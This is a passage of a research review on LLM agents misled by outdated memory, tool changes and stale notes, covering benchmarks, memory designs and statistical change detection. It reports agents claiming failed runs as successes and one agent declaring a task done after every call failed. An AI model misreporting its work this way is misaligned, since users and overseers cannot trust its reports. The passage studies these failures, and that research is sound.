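An agent's own successful call is enough to make it repeat an old field, and old documentation left in the conversation cannot explain most of this copying. Xu and colleagues examined 144 earlier tasks in which the two versions differed in a field name or in structure. The agent had never opened the documentation in 135 of them, yet it repeated the old field in 61% of those runs.

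The agents also reported failed runs as successes, in 347 of 348 cases with complete documentation and in 92% with incomplete documentation. The service had confirmed each call, so these reports need not be deliberate deception, but an agent could have found the error by reading the stored result. When the tool definition listed the new field or the documentation gave the new meaning, agents used the old form and then read the result in 97 runs, 94 of which succeeded. They used the old form without reading the result in 184 runs, 183 of which failed. Qwen3.8-Flash read the result after every write and recovered every time, while MiniMax-M3 never read it and succeeded in 5% of runs.

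Agents failed more often when they had more out-of-date experience. They succeeded in 46% of final tasks after one earlier task, 33% after three, and 26% after ten. With valid experience, success stayed between 97% and 100%. Laplace's rule has the same weakness. Its estimate is higher after ten successes than after one, but ten successes cannot show that nothing has changed since.

### Notes, files and scripts

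Moving the experience out of the conversation reduced the harm but did not eliminate it. Xu and colleagues tested this with final tasks that an agent could hardly complete without its memory. For example, the user introduced two people as "my review panel" and later asked for a meeting with the panel. Without the earlier task, agents succeeded in 3% to 10% of cases.

| Where the agent keeps its experience | Valid | Out of date |
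|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 100% | 47% |
| Memory file | 99% | 72% |
| Three retrieved notes | 96% | 76% |
| Script with a note | 91% | 61% |

Even out-of-date memory was far better than none here, because it still contained the names. In at least 95% of runs, the agent's first call had the right content, such as the right people, but it used a field or value that failed. The agent therefore has to correct one detail without deleting the rest of the record, a skill that *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) tests directly.

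Agents do not always act on the information they retrieve from memory. In a difficult set of tests in *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the retrieved text contained the correct, latest value in 55 episodes, but the agent acted on it in only 30. Because an agent can ignore a correct record as well as copy an outdated one, better retrieval alone would not solve the problem.

### What the remedies gain and cost

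Xu and colleagues tried several additions to the final task, each time with out-of-date experience in the conversation. In the table, "system prompt" means the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. The number of model calls is a rough measure of cost, and an agent with valid experience needed about three.

| Addition | Success, complete documentation | Calls | Success, incomplete documentation | Calls |
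|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 4.0 | 23% | 4.8 |
| Version number and update notice | 50% | 3.9 | not tested | |
| System prompt: read the documentation first | 29% | 4.0 | not tested | |
| User's request: read the documentation first | 99% | 3.7 | 25% | 5.1 |
| Documentation pasted into the system prompt | 54% | 3.5 | not tested | |
| Documentation pasted into the user's request | 99% | 2.9 | not tested | |
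| Service returns the stored result after every write | 79% | 4.6 | not tested | |
| Instruction to check the stored result and correct it | 91% | 6.5 | 69% | 10.6 |

The position of an instruction mattered greatly. Telling agents in the system prompt to read the documentation first made things worse. They followed this instruction in 98% of earlier tasks but only 4% of final ones, perhaps because they thought their first search was enough. GLM-5.3-Flash gave this reason in one run, writing that it could search again but already knew the format.

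When the same instruction was in the user's request, every agent searched, and success rose to 99%. However, even when nothing had changed, the instruction raised the number of calls from 2.9 to 3.6 and the amount of input text by 40%. When the documentation omitted the answer, every agent still searched, but success barely improved.

Checking the result works even then, but it takes more than twice as many calls as an agent with valid experience needs. The agents usually made the wrong change first and repaired it afterwards. This is acceptable for a calendar entry, but an agent cannot recall an email it has sent to the wrong person.

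Making the service return the stored result takes fewer resources, but in 59 of the 77 remaining failures, the agent received a result that showed the error and did not try again. A service could also reject unknown fields, which would turn some silent changes into visible errors. Xu and colleagues did not test this, and it would not help when the number 1 remains valid but its meaning changes from the highest priority to the lowest.

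### Why earlier tests may have missed the problem

Researchers often test agent memory with a history they have written themselves. Xu and colleagues compared such histories with the agents' own. Agents with out-of-date experience succeeded in 88% of tasks when the hand-written history included a step that checked the stored result, but in only 46% when the history came from a task they had done themselves. Agents given the hand-written history copied the checking step along with the outdated call, and 84% of them read back their result, compared with 30% of agents using their own history. Without the checking step, success with the hand-written history fell to 58%.

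A test that uses tidy, hand-written histories can therefore miss most of the harm. The same result suggests that agents could also pick up good habits through experience-following if the stored examples include a check.

The percentages in *Experience Rot* do not estimate how often deployed agents fail, because the services are small and synthetic, each changes in only one detail, and no change produces an error message. All six models also ran in one simple agent loop, without the planning and verification steps that some commercial agents have, and none was a Claude, GPT or Gemini model. Qwen3.8-Flash's recoveries show that the failure is avoidable even in this loop.

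### When a reliable tool starts to fail

In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the service accepted the outdated call, so the failure was hidden. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) examines a change that causes visible failures. In the main test, an agent arranges meetings over 90 turns and has three groups of tools for finding a free time. The groups do the same job, but only one works at a time, and the others return a bare failure message. The working group changes without notice after turn 15, and in some branches of the test it changes again after turns 40 and 65.

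The design comes from the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person sorts cards by a rule that the examiner changes without warning. The person has to infer the new rule from being told "right" or "wrong".

Ye's score measures how exclusively the agent uses the working group. For each period after a possible change, let s be the share of the agent's calls that go to the working group. The score is the product of these shares:

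Φ = s₁ × s₂ × s₃

An agent that sends half its calls to the right group in all three periods scores 0.5³, or about 0.13.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro tended to commit to one group. In one run, it chose a group at the start and kept using it through two changes. When all its calls failed, it took a time from a time-zone tool, drafted the invitation and reported that the task was done. GPT-5.5 hedged by calling the working group along with others. Its average score was only 0.14, but when a group that had never worked before became the working one after turn 40, GPT-5.5 still completed 87% of the turns that followed. A low score can therefore mean that an agent failed or that it made unnecessary calls out of caution.

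Ye then added a prompt with instructions to keep using the tool that had last succeeded, switch groups as soon as it failed, and not mix groups.

| Model | Score without the prompt | Score with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 |

The two models that improved also had the higher scores on a general index of ability. Part of GPT-5.5's gain comes from how Ye measures success, because the prompt forbids the mixing that the score penalises. But the prompt also eliminated turns in which either model missed a newly working group altogether. Without the prompt, these made up 18% of turns for GPT-5.5 and 36% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

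Agents do not seem to fail mainly because they lack information. In a small follow-up, Ye used the failure messages to tell agents that the tool was temporarily unavailable, and the scores of GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro hardly changed. Habit does not explain every failure either. MiMo-V2.5 had settled firmly on the previously working group in only 2 of 16 runs, so it often had trouble finding the right tools rather than giving up the old ones.

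### The human parallel

People show a similar pattern, which psychologists call the Einstellung effect. In 1942, Abraham Luchins reported experiments in which people measured out an amount of water with three jars. If the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100, the solution is to fill the largest jar, then use it to fill the first jar once and the third jar twice (127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100). After several such problems, many people use the same method for jars of 23, 49 and 3 and a target of 20, although 23 − 3 is enough. Xu and colleagues also mention a 2008 study of chess experts, who kept attending to a familiar solution while they reported looking for a better one.

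People and language models may repeat old actions for different reasons, even though the behaviour looks similar. A person may repeat a method to save effort or because it draws their attention away from alternatives, while a language model may repeat a call because its training favours text that continues a pattern. Xu and colleagues note the resemblance but do not claim a common mechanism. The outcomes also differ, since the old method in Luchins's problem still works and is only slower, while the agents' old calls fail.

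The term "mental set" is easy to apply too broadly. *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o needed several steps for mathematical problems that people can solve in one, and interprets this as a sign of mental set. But the models may calculate more accurately in small steps, and the study's worked examples improved their performance.

### Is it rational not to check?

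An agent that checked everything would waste a great deal of effort, so perhaps these agents are right to trust their experience. Suppose a check costs 1, always reveals a change, and prevents an error that would cost 20. If the chance of a change is q, skipping the check costs 20q on average. Checking pays when

20q > 1, or q > 5%

If an interface changes between uses only 1% of the time, the agent should skip checking for changes and accept an occasional failure. An experiment that exposes half of the experienced agents to a change would make this sensible policy look like a mistake.

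Xu and colleagues' results give a similar threshold. Reading the documentation took about 0.6 extra model calls when nothing had changed, and it raised the success rate by 54 percentage points when something had. If failing a task is as bad as using 20 extra model calls, reading is worthwhile once the chance of a change exceeds about 6%. Reading incomplete documentation hardly raised the success rate, so it would rarely be worthwhile.

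But if the agents were weighing the effort of checking against its benefit, they would check more when a change became more likely. When Xu and colleagues announced that the service had been updated, the share of agents that searched the documentation before acting rose only from 4% to 7%. The effort of checking cannot explain the "attendees" error either, because the new field name was already in the agent's prompt.

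#### Elapsed time

Time should matter as well. If a service has a 1% chance of changing each week, the chance that it has changed passes 5% after six weeks. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents take elapsed time into account. They wrote conversations in which an agent had already looked something up, varied the time before the user's next question, and asked people whether the agent should look again. They then measured how often 18 models agreed with people's judgments where these were clear, using a score where guessing would get 50%. Even with a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65%. For most models, the timestamps increased lookups both where people wanted one and where they did not.

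A general reminder that time had passed helped little. Detailed rules with examples helped some reasoning models, and training on such cases greatly improved several small open models. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Human preference is also only an approximate guide to the best decision.

#### What is at stake

The threshold also depends on what the agent is about to do. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a stored shipping address. Suppose the address has a 2% chance of being wrong. If the agent is sending routine documents and an error would cost 20, the expected loss is 0.4, which is less than the cost of a check. If it is sending a valuable item and an error would cost 2,000, the expected loss is 40, and the agent should confirm the address. A check is useful only if its result could change what the agent does.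 If the available checks are unreliable and an error would be serious enough, the agent should skip the check and decline to act.

Wang and colleagues built a separate program that applies this reasoning before an agent acts. In a simulated environment, it spent 34% less on checks than a fixed policy with the same information and let no harmful action through. The result shows that the distinction is useful, but not that agents draw it themselves, because the program makes the decision.

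In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026), each agent inherited six short notes and chose which to check. One note warned against a tempting action, and in some runs a newer record had withdrawn that warning. Agents that could check two notes checked the warning in 17% of runs, compared with 33% expected by chance. With four checks, they checked it in 88.7% of runs, compared with 67% by chance. The agents were willing to check the warning but gave it low priority when they could check only a few notes.

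Showing the agents the date of the latest record did not measurably improve their choices. In a version of the test with three notes that limit a possible action, telling the agents to prefer such notes worked almost every time. Nakayashiki adds that the experiment does not prove the agents' choices irrational on average, because it does not establish how often such warnings go out of date in practice.

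#### When the odds are in the prompt

Models can do much better when the prompt spells out the decision. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) evaluated seven models on 324 scenarios in which they had to decide whether to rely on a partner, check its work or help it. The prompts stated how the partner behaved and what each action cost. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 96.9% of the scenarios. The other models often checked too much. In 32 cases where a test cost more than it was worth, Claude Sonnet 5 chose to test in 29 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26.

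This is the opposite of the error in *Experience Rot*, where agents hardly ever checked. The models and tasks differ, so the comparison is only suggestive. A plausible explanation is that an agent that sees a list of costs and options treats checking as a decision, while an agent with a successful call in its history may never consider checking. Statistical tests for change could supply an estimate of q, but an agent that never considers checking would not use it.

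Sometimes an agent notices the change and still does not act on it. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, tested agents with conversations about dated events. In one example, a user books a medical check-up for 6 May, then returns on 5 June and asks how to plan the evening. Many agents looked up the date, wrote in their reasoning that the appointment had passed, and then told the user to prepare for it. This error disappeared when the prompt stated that the date had passed. However, agents that no longer treated an appointment as upcoming often assumed, without evidence, that the user had attended it.

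## Keeping an agent's stored experience up to date

Suppose an agent has saved a note with the address of a delivery folder and the delivery rules, such as whether it may overwrite an existing file. An administrator then moves the folder without changing the rules, so the agent needs to update only the address. If it finds the new folder but doesn't save the address, it will have to search again next time. If it carelessly rewrites the whole note, it may lose rules that are still correct. The agent can still complete today's delivery after making either mistake, so a test that counts only completed tasks wouldn't detect them.

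Agents that use online tools probably face such changes often. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied the published histories of 515 servers that offer tools to language models through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1%.

Liu and colleagues then had a language model make similar changes to 123 servers and tested 12 models on the old and new versions. GPT-5.4's score fell by 13.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 14.4%. Out-of-date memory cannot explain these drops, because the agents started each task with a current description of the tools and no record of the earlier version. Some of the new versions were apparently harder to use. A test of memory therefore has to separate the harm from old records from the difficulty of the new environment.

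### Correcting one detail and keeping the rest

*Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* introduces ReScopeBench, a test with 352 tasks in 18 simulated applications, including a cinema's booking system and a file store. In each application, an agent works through 16 to 32 tasks in a row. The researchers make 26 unannounced changes along the way, although an agent that uses an old value may get an error message. Some change where things are, and others change the rules, such as which discount applies to which ticket. Lookups and actions use up a limited budget, so an agent cannot rediscover everything for each task.

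Each of 20 models went through every series of tasks twice, once keeping its notes, skills and history from task to task and once with them cleared after each task. The table shows scores out of 100 for some of the models. The last column gives the share of required corrections the agent had saved by the end of the first task affected by a change.

| Model | All tasks, experience cleared | All tasks, experience kept | First affected task, experience kept | Corrections saved |
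|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 25.9 | 81.1 | 50.4 | 37.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25.9 | 77.5 | 42.1 | 29.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.9 | 75.0 | 46.8 | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1 | 15.0 | 12.4 | 12.9% |
| Average of all 20 models | 18.4 | 59.8 | 35.6 | 24.9% |

Every model did better when it kept its experience, and the average score more than tripled, even though parts of that experience went out of date. The two runs had the same tasks, tools, budgets and changes, so the difference between them shows the overall benefit of keeping experience. The size of that difference depends on the budgets, because if lookups didn't count against them, an agent without notes could look everything up and the gap would shrink.

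The drop at the first affected task is harder to interpret because those tasks may also be more difficult than average. The researchers therefore subtracted the score without experience from the score with experience on the same task. This advantage fell by 36 to 40 points when a change affected where things were, which items were available or which tools an operation needed. By the fourth affected task, it had almost fully recovered after location changes but was still about 9 points lower after tool changes.

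The design cannot show how much of the drop came from following old notes and how much from not yet knowing the new facts. Separating the two would require a third group of agents with correct notes about the new version, like the agents with valid experience in *Experience Rot*. Each model was also run only once per condition, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

To study revision separately from first-time learning, the researchers followed 487 cases in which a change made only part of an agent's previously correct notes false. The agents were much better at preserving correct notes than at correcting false ones. Their notes contained 21% of the replacement content after the first affected task and 65% after the fourth, while they kept 88% to 91% of the still-valid content over the same four tasks.

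The delay was partly because the agents had not yet come across the new facts. In the file store, the researchers tracked 122 changed facts. Agents had looked up 21 of the replacements by the end of the first affected task and 118 by the end of the fourth. Even then, the notes lacked the correct value for 26 of those 118. The agents had never saved 12 of these values and had saved but then lost the other 14. One model wrote the new folder addresses into its memory file while a saved skill still contained the old ones.

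A successful correction by GPT-5.5 shows what the task requires. Its delivery failed after a folder moved, and the error message incorrectly cited the delivery policy, which had not changed. The agent saved a warning that its note might be out of date. Two tasks later, it looked up both the folder and the policy, replaced the address and kept five other settings. It then used the corrected note for five more deliveries without looking anything up again.

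Agents can also check too much. In one task, an agent had a budget of 17 units to correct four clinical forms. Each correction used 2 units and each lookup used 5, so the agent could make at most one lookup and still correct every form. GPT-5.4 had all the necessary information in its notes but made three lookups, which left enough units for only one correction. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 relied on their notes and corrected all four forms with 8 units. A single lookup was reasonable because of an earlier warning about one of the forms, and Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro made one and still corrected all four.

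### Finding out what else has become false

A new fact can invalidate an old note without mentioning it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an assistant that they cycle to work every day and, months later, that they have broken a leg. A search for notes about commuting will still find the one about cycling, but the assistant should not plan a bicycle route for this week.

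Chao and colleagues wrote 400 scenarios of this sort and hid them in long conversation histories. In half, the new information is about the same fact as the old note, as when a user who lived in Seattle signs a lease in Portland. In the other half, it is about a related fact, like the broken leg. The best model they tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55.2% of the questions correctly, but its results depended heavily on how the user asked.

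| Type of question | Example | Same fact changed | Related fact changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the old fact still holds | Does the user still cycle to work? | 92% | 69% |
| Depends on the fact without mentioning it | Can you suggest a commute for this week? | 71% | 55% |
| Assumes that the old fact is true | As the user cycles daily, can you plan the bike's maintenance? | 30% | 14% |

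The model could often tell that a note was out of date when asked, but it still relied on the note when the question assumed the note was true. Some of the scenarios are debatable, though. In one, the assistant is expected to conclude that a user no longer lives in Portland because they found a scorpion in their boot during dry heat. The user might be on holiday, in which case overwriting the address would create a new error.

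Separate memory programs did not solve the problem. The best existing one usually gave the model the new information, but it also kept the old note and treated both as equally valid. When new information arrived, the program found the relevant old note in 60.5% of cases, but it classified only 3.3% of those notes as needing an update.

Chao and colleagues built a prototype, CUPMem, that makes this decision when it stores the new information. It compares the information with existing notes, including notes on other subjects that the change might affect. It then keeps each note, replaces it, marks it as out of date or marks the matter as unknown. The agent may base its answers only on notes that are still current. With GPT-4o-mini as the model, CUPMem raised overall accuracy from 8.7% to 68.0%.

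The gain was largest for questions that assumed the old fact. On requests that merely depended on it, CUPMem reached only 32% and 43%, below Gemini 3.1 Pro with no memory program. Retiring a note is useful, but the agent still has to use the new fact in its plans. *PACMI* (2026) proposes a similar system that tracks which notes depend on one another, so that when one becomes invalid the agent can re-examine the rest. The system also keeps invalid notes as a historical record.

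### Keeping a history of corrections

An old note may become useful again. A company may return to an earlier version of its software, or some of its customers may still use that version. Some changes also recur, like the spring floods that close the delivery robot's bridge.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EvoArena*, propose a method called EvoMem that adds a history to an agent's existing memory:

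1. The agent updates its notes in its usual way.
2. If the update revises or overwrites something, the program saves a patch with the old content, the new content, the reason for the change and the evidence for it. Information that is merely new needs no patch.
3. For each later task, the agent receives its latest notes along with any patches that seem relevant.

EvoMem was tested on sequences of terminal tasks, software projects and conversations in which a user's preferences shift. In one sequence, the agent must publish the same web page on the same port each time, while the deployment method, folder, permissions and rules for code branches change from version to version.

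Agents without EvoMem solved 39.6% of the tasks on average. EvoMem raised that average by only 1.5 percentage points, but it raised scores by 3.7 points on measures that reward unbroken success over a whole sequence. The effect varied widely. GPT-5.5 completed 45.5% of the terminal sequences with EvoMem and 31.8% without it, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6 each did 2 to 3 points worse with it on the individual software tasks.

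The history helped most when the answer depended on how things had developed. EvoMem gained 5.2 points on questions about how a user's preferences developed over time, but lost about one point on questions where the agent had to choose between conflicting preferences. In the terminal tasks, the gain was 8.3 points when terms from a patch reappeared in the agent's reasoning or commands, and 2.6 points otherwise. The tasks with the larger gain were also much easier for agents without EvoMem, so this comparison does not prove that using the patches caused the improvement.

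### Drawing the lessons afresh

Many agents save general lessons drawn from their records, because a lesson is shorter than a full record. A wrong lesson can return after it is deleted. Suppose an agent wrongly concludes that a shop's search box accepts only one word, and from then on types one word at a time. Someone deletes the lesson, but the agent later reviews its records, finds that all its successful searches used one word, and draws the same conclusion again. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction.

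Their remedy is to save only records of the agent's actions, the responses and the outcome. For each new task, the agent retrieves similar records and either uses them directly or draws advice from them, such as a plan based on past successes or a warning based on past failures. A selection rule chooses among these options according to what worked on similar tasks. The agent discards any advice after the task.

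The researchers compared this design with three kinds of permanent memory, using three open models on simulated household tasks, online shopping and science experiments. The average success rate was 59.9% with temporary advice, 53.5% with permanent records only, 49.0% with permanent lessons only and 49.3% with both. In a more direct comparison, they changed only whether the agent kept its advice. Discarding it raised the success rate on the household tasks from 26.7% to 54.7% for Llama-4-Scout, a weaker model, but only from 92.7% to 96.0% for Qwen3-Coder-Next.

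Repeated rewriting can also spoil lessons that were useful at first. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found that agents that kept condensing their records into a text memory often improved briefly and then declined, sometimes below the level of agents with no memory. GPT-5.4 began to fail at puzzles it had solved without memory. The same records produced different lessons depending on how the updates were ordered and grouped, so the fault lay in the condensing, not the experience.

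These results favour keeping the original records, but they do not show that deriving fresh lessons from them works when the environment changes, because the tasks Wang and colleagues used did not change over time. Their rule for choosing between kinds of advice gives more weight to recent outcomes, but their method for retrieving records does not. If a delivery folder had moved, the agent could retrieve five old successes and derive the old address again.

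### Storing experience as code

Storing experience as code lets a system check whether the parts fit together by running them, whereas contradictions between text notes can go unnoticed. In *Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks* (2026), an agent writes its experience as two sets of Python programs. One describes the objects in the environment, such as the ingredients and grid positions needed to craft a block. The other describes procedures, such as how to repair a wrongly filled grid, and every procedure must use the object descriptions. After each task, the agent proposes changes, and the system saves them only if every procedure still runs.

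In a crafting game, the agent succeeded in 49.6% of tasks with this check and 39.3% without it. A simple agent with no memory between tasks succeeded in 41.0%, so using unchecked code was slightly worse than starting afresh. The method was less successful at household tasks, completing 41.7% compared with 60.1% for a system with written lessons. All these agents used GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025.

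The shared descriptions could make revision easier. If many procedures look up the folder's address in one place, the agent can correct them all by changing one line. But the check only confirms that the programs run together. If a calendar service renamed a field, a procedure that still sends the old name would pass, because the agent's code is still consistent. The researchers tested the method in environments with stable rules and leave environments with changing rules to future work.

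### Abstract lessons or detailed records

Researchers disagree about how much detail an agent should keep. In *Experience Compression Spectrum*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) place memories, skills and rules on a single scale from detailed to highly condensed. They also found that researchers who study agent memory and those who study agent skills cite each other in fewer than 1% of references, which may have helped prolong the disagreement.

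Hu, Long and Wang (2026), in *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory*, found that abstract memories transfer better to other tasks than detailed ones. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) found the same for coding agents. In one case, an agent received the full record of a house-price prediction task, copied its exact commands into a different project and got errors. A short lesson from the same task advised the agent to inspect the requirements and adapt to changes in software libraries, without specifying commands.

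Zhao, Wang and colleagues (*Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, 2026) tested whether agents use such lessons at all. They tampered with the contents of four existing memory systems, for example by shuffling the steps of a detailed record or replacing a lesson with an irrelevant one or meaningless symbols. If an agent relies on a memory, tampering with it should change the agent's behaviour. Across 13 models, tampering with detailed records usually reduced success considerably, while tampering with condensed lessons usually made little difference.

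In a system that stored only lessons, removing them lowered success on web tasks, but replacing them with irrelevant text or symbols hardly did. The agents seem to have benefited from having some text in the lessons' place, whatever it said. On some question-answering tasks, neither kind of memory mattered much, probably because the models could already answer without it.

Both findings can be true because they answer different questions. Hu and colleagues compared how well memories transfer to other tasks, and Zhao and colleagues measured how much an agent's behaviour depends on a memory's content. An agent that copies a detailed record will go wrong when the details don't fit, but it won't be misled by a vague lesson it ignores. Abstract memories could therefore work better on unfamiliar tasks partly because they do less harm. Repeating the transfer experiments with scrambled lessons would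 test this. If the scrambled lessons worked as well as the real ones, the advantage would not come from the lessons' content.

How closely new tasks resemble old ones probably matters too. Wang and colleagues tested agents on new tasks that closely resembled old ones, and detailed records did better than permanent lessons in seven of nine comparisons. Agents also don't always ignore condensed lessons. Zhao and colleagues examined web tasks that an agent had completed without lessons but failed with them. They found cases where the agent had been drawn away from the user's goal or had trusted a lesson about a page's layout without looking at the page.

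When an environment changes, specific details usually become false first. If a delivery folder moves, its saved address is wrong, but the lesson "look up the delivery folder before filing" still holds. However, following that lesson requires a lookup every time, and in ReScopeBench much of the benefit of experience came from not repeating lookups. An agent that keeps only general lessons would lose that part of the benefit.

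One possible compromise is to store each lesson with its evidence. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory methods, warns that a stored procedure leaves out the evidence that justified it, so an agent may keep a shortcut that worked in one test as if it were a general skill. The system in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) links each lesson to the record it came from, so the agent can check during a task whether the lesson applies. But a record made before the environment changed would still support the old lesson, so the agent also needs current evidence about the environment.

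## Detecting a change and deciding how much of the past to discard

Each time an action works or fails, the agent gets some evidence about its current environment, but a single failure is weak evidence of a change. Suppose the bridge was open on 90 of the delivery robot's last 100 trips. Occasional closures are normal, and a robot that deleted its records after each one would never learn how often the bridge is open. But if the bridge is now open only half the time, it is worth 5 per trip on average, and the robot should take the long road, which is worth 6. Laplace's rule is very slow to reflect this, because the old successes keep its estimate above 0.6 for about 300 more trips.

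### The CUSUM test

Factories have the same problem when a machine starts to produce more faulty parts. One of the earliest methods of quality control, the Shewhart chart, compares only the latest measurement with a limit. A robot that sees only "open" or "closed" could not use it sensibly, because it would have to raise an alarm at every closure or at none. The statistician E. S. Page's cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence from many results. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, describe the general method. For the bridge, it works like this:

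1. Choose the normal success rate, here 90%, and a changed rate worth detecting, here 50%.
2. Start a score W at 0.
3. After each trip, add the logarithm of how much likelier the result is at the changed rate than at the normal one. A success adds ln(0.5/0.9) = −0.59, and a failure adds ln(0.5/0.1) = 1.61.
4. If W is now below 0, set it to 0.
5. If W reaches a threshold b, raise an alarm.

In symbols, with f₀ and f₁ as the probabilities of a result x before and after the change:

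W ← max(0, W + ln(f₁(x)/f₀(x)))

At the normal rate, the score changes by 0.9 × (−0.59) + 0.1 × 1.61 = −0.37 per trip on average, so it keeps falling back to 0. After the change, it rises by an average of 0.5 × (−0.59) + 0.5 × 1.61 = 0.51 per trip. Step 4 prevents a long run of successes from pushing the score far below 0, which later failures would have to offset. Laplace's rule has no such step, so it reacts slowly after a long record.

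The threshold b determines how often the robot gets a false alarm. Setting b = ln 1,000 = 6.91 guarantees an average of at least 1,000 trips between false alarms. After the change, the score needs about 14 trips (6.91/0.51) to reach the threshold. The table shows one possible run, which is a little quicker.

| Trip after the change | Bridge | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | closed | 1.61 |
| 2 | open | 1.02 |
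| 3 | closed | 2.63 |
| 4 | closed | 4.24 |
| 5 | open | 3.65 |
| 6 | closed | 5.26 |
| 7 | open | 4.67 |
| 8 | closed | 6.28 |
| 9 | open | 5.70 |
| 10 | closed | 7.31 (alarm) |

The robot can also use the score to decide how much of the past to discard. The change most likely happened just after the score was last at 0, so the robot can drop its records from before trip 1 and keep these ten. From them it would estimate that the bridge is open 40% of the time, which is a little too low because alarms tend to follow a bad run. If the bridge closes permanently, five closures in a row are enough to raise the alarm from a score of 0, whereas Laplace's rule would need 50.

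A higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection. The added delay is modest because detection time grows only with the logarithm of the average time between false alarms. A threshold of 13.8 gives an average of at least a million trips between false alarms and detects the change in about 27 trips. The size of the change affects the delay more. A test designed to detect a fall from 90% to 80% takes about 156 trips, even if it allows one false alarm per 1,000 trips.

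Other detection methods face such delays too. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Gary Lorden's work, describes his 1971 proof that CUSUM's worst-case delay is close to the shortest possible when false alarms are very rare. To react much faster, a robot needs better information, such as a notice of roadworks.

### Changes that the test misses

A test designed for a fall to 50% may never react to a smaller fall. If the bridge is open 75% of the time, for example, the score still drifts slightly downwards. Missing this change does no harm, because the bridge is still the better route at a value of 7.5. An engineer should therefore set the test to detect changes that would alter the agent's decision.

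Failures that look like successes are more dangerous. If a service accepts an outdated call without an error message, a failure lowers the score by 0.59 instead of raising it by 1.61. If half of all failures look like successes, a fall to 50% looks like a fall to 75%, and the score again drifts downwards, so the test can miss the change. A more sensitive test could detect the apparent fall to 75%, but if all the failures look like successes, no test of the results could detect the change. The agent would first have to check what its actions did.

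The test also gets no data about an option the agent has stopped using. Suppose the robot switches to the long road and engineers then repair the bridge, so that it is again open 90% of the time. With the same limit on false alarms, the robot needs about 19 bridge trips to detect the improvement. If it tries the bridge on one trip in 20, that takes about 380 trips. Before the repair, the robot loses 1 on average each time it tries the bridge. It could avoid this loss by never trying the bridge, but then it would keep taking the road and lose 3 on every trip after the repair.

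### Forgetting gradually

CUSUM suits sudden changes that separate long stable periods. If rust closes the bridge a little more often every month, no single moment divides outdated records from current ones. A simple alternative is a sliding window, which uses only the latest w results.

The best length for the window is a compromise between noise and staleness. Suppose each reward has a random error with variance 1, and the true average reward drifts by 0.01 per step. The average of w rewards has a variance of 1/w, so a longer window reduces the noise. But the rewards in the window are about w/2 steps old on average, so their average lags behind the truth by about 0.01w/2. The expected squared error is the variance plus the square of this lag:

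error ≈ 1/w + (0.01w)²/4

| Window | Error from noise | Error from staleness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.001 | 0.201 |
| 27 | 0.037 | 0.018 | 0.055 |
| 200 | 0.005 | 1.000 | 1.005 |

The error is smallest when the window w is about 27 results. An agent that remembers 200 results has 40 times as much data as one that remembers five, but its error is five times as large. In general, for noise variance σ² and drift δ per step, the best window is (2σ²/δ²)^(1/3). If the drift is eight times faster, the best window is a quarter as long, or about seven steps. With no drift, the agent should keep all its past results.

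Discounting has much the same effect as a window, but without a sharp cut-off. At each step, the agent multiplies the weight of every old result by a factor slightly below 1. With a factor of 0.93, the error in this example is about 0.054, almost the same as with the best window. Many ordinary learning agents already forget gradually in this way. For example, a value estimate that moves a tenth of the way towards each new reward is a discounted average with a factor of 0.9.

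An agent can also forget different parts of its experience at different speeds. *Near-Optimal Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (Chen and Luo, 2022) studies agents that must reach a goal at the lowest total cost. It shows that changes in transition probabilities can force larger losses than equally large changes in costs. One of its algorithms therefore uses separate windows for costs and transitions. A delivery robot might likewise update its estimate of a toll and its map of passable streets on different schedules.

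### The loss that no agent can avoid

To choose a window, an engineer has to know how fast the environment changes. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, asked how well an agent could do even with this knowledge. They measured change by adding up, over all steps, the largest change in any action's average reward:

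total variation = Σ maxₖ |μₖ(t+1) − μₖ(t)|

Here μₖ(t) is the average reward of action k at step t. The variation budget V is an upper limit on this total. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a single fall from 0.9 to 0.5 adds 0.4 to the total, and a drift of 0.01 per step adds the same amount over 40 steps.

Besbes and colleagues proved that an agent's dynamic regret, its loss against the best action at every moment, grows in the worst case at least in proportion to V^(1/3) T^(2/3), where T is the number of steps. The idea of the proof is to construct a task that keeps changing just before the agent can learn it:

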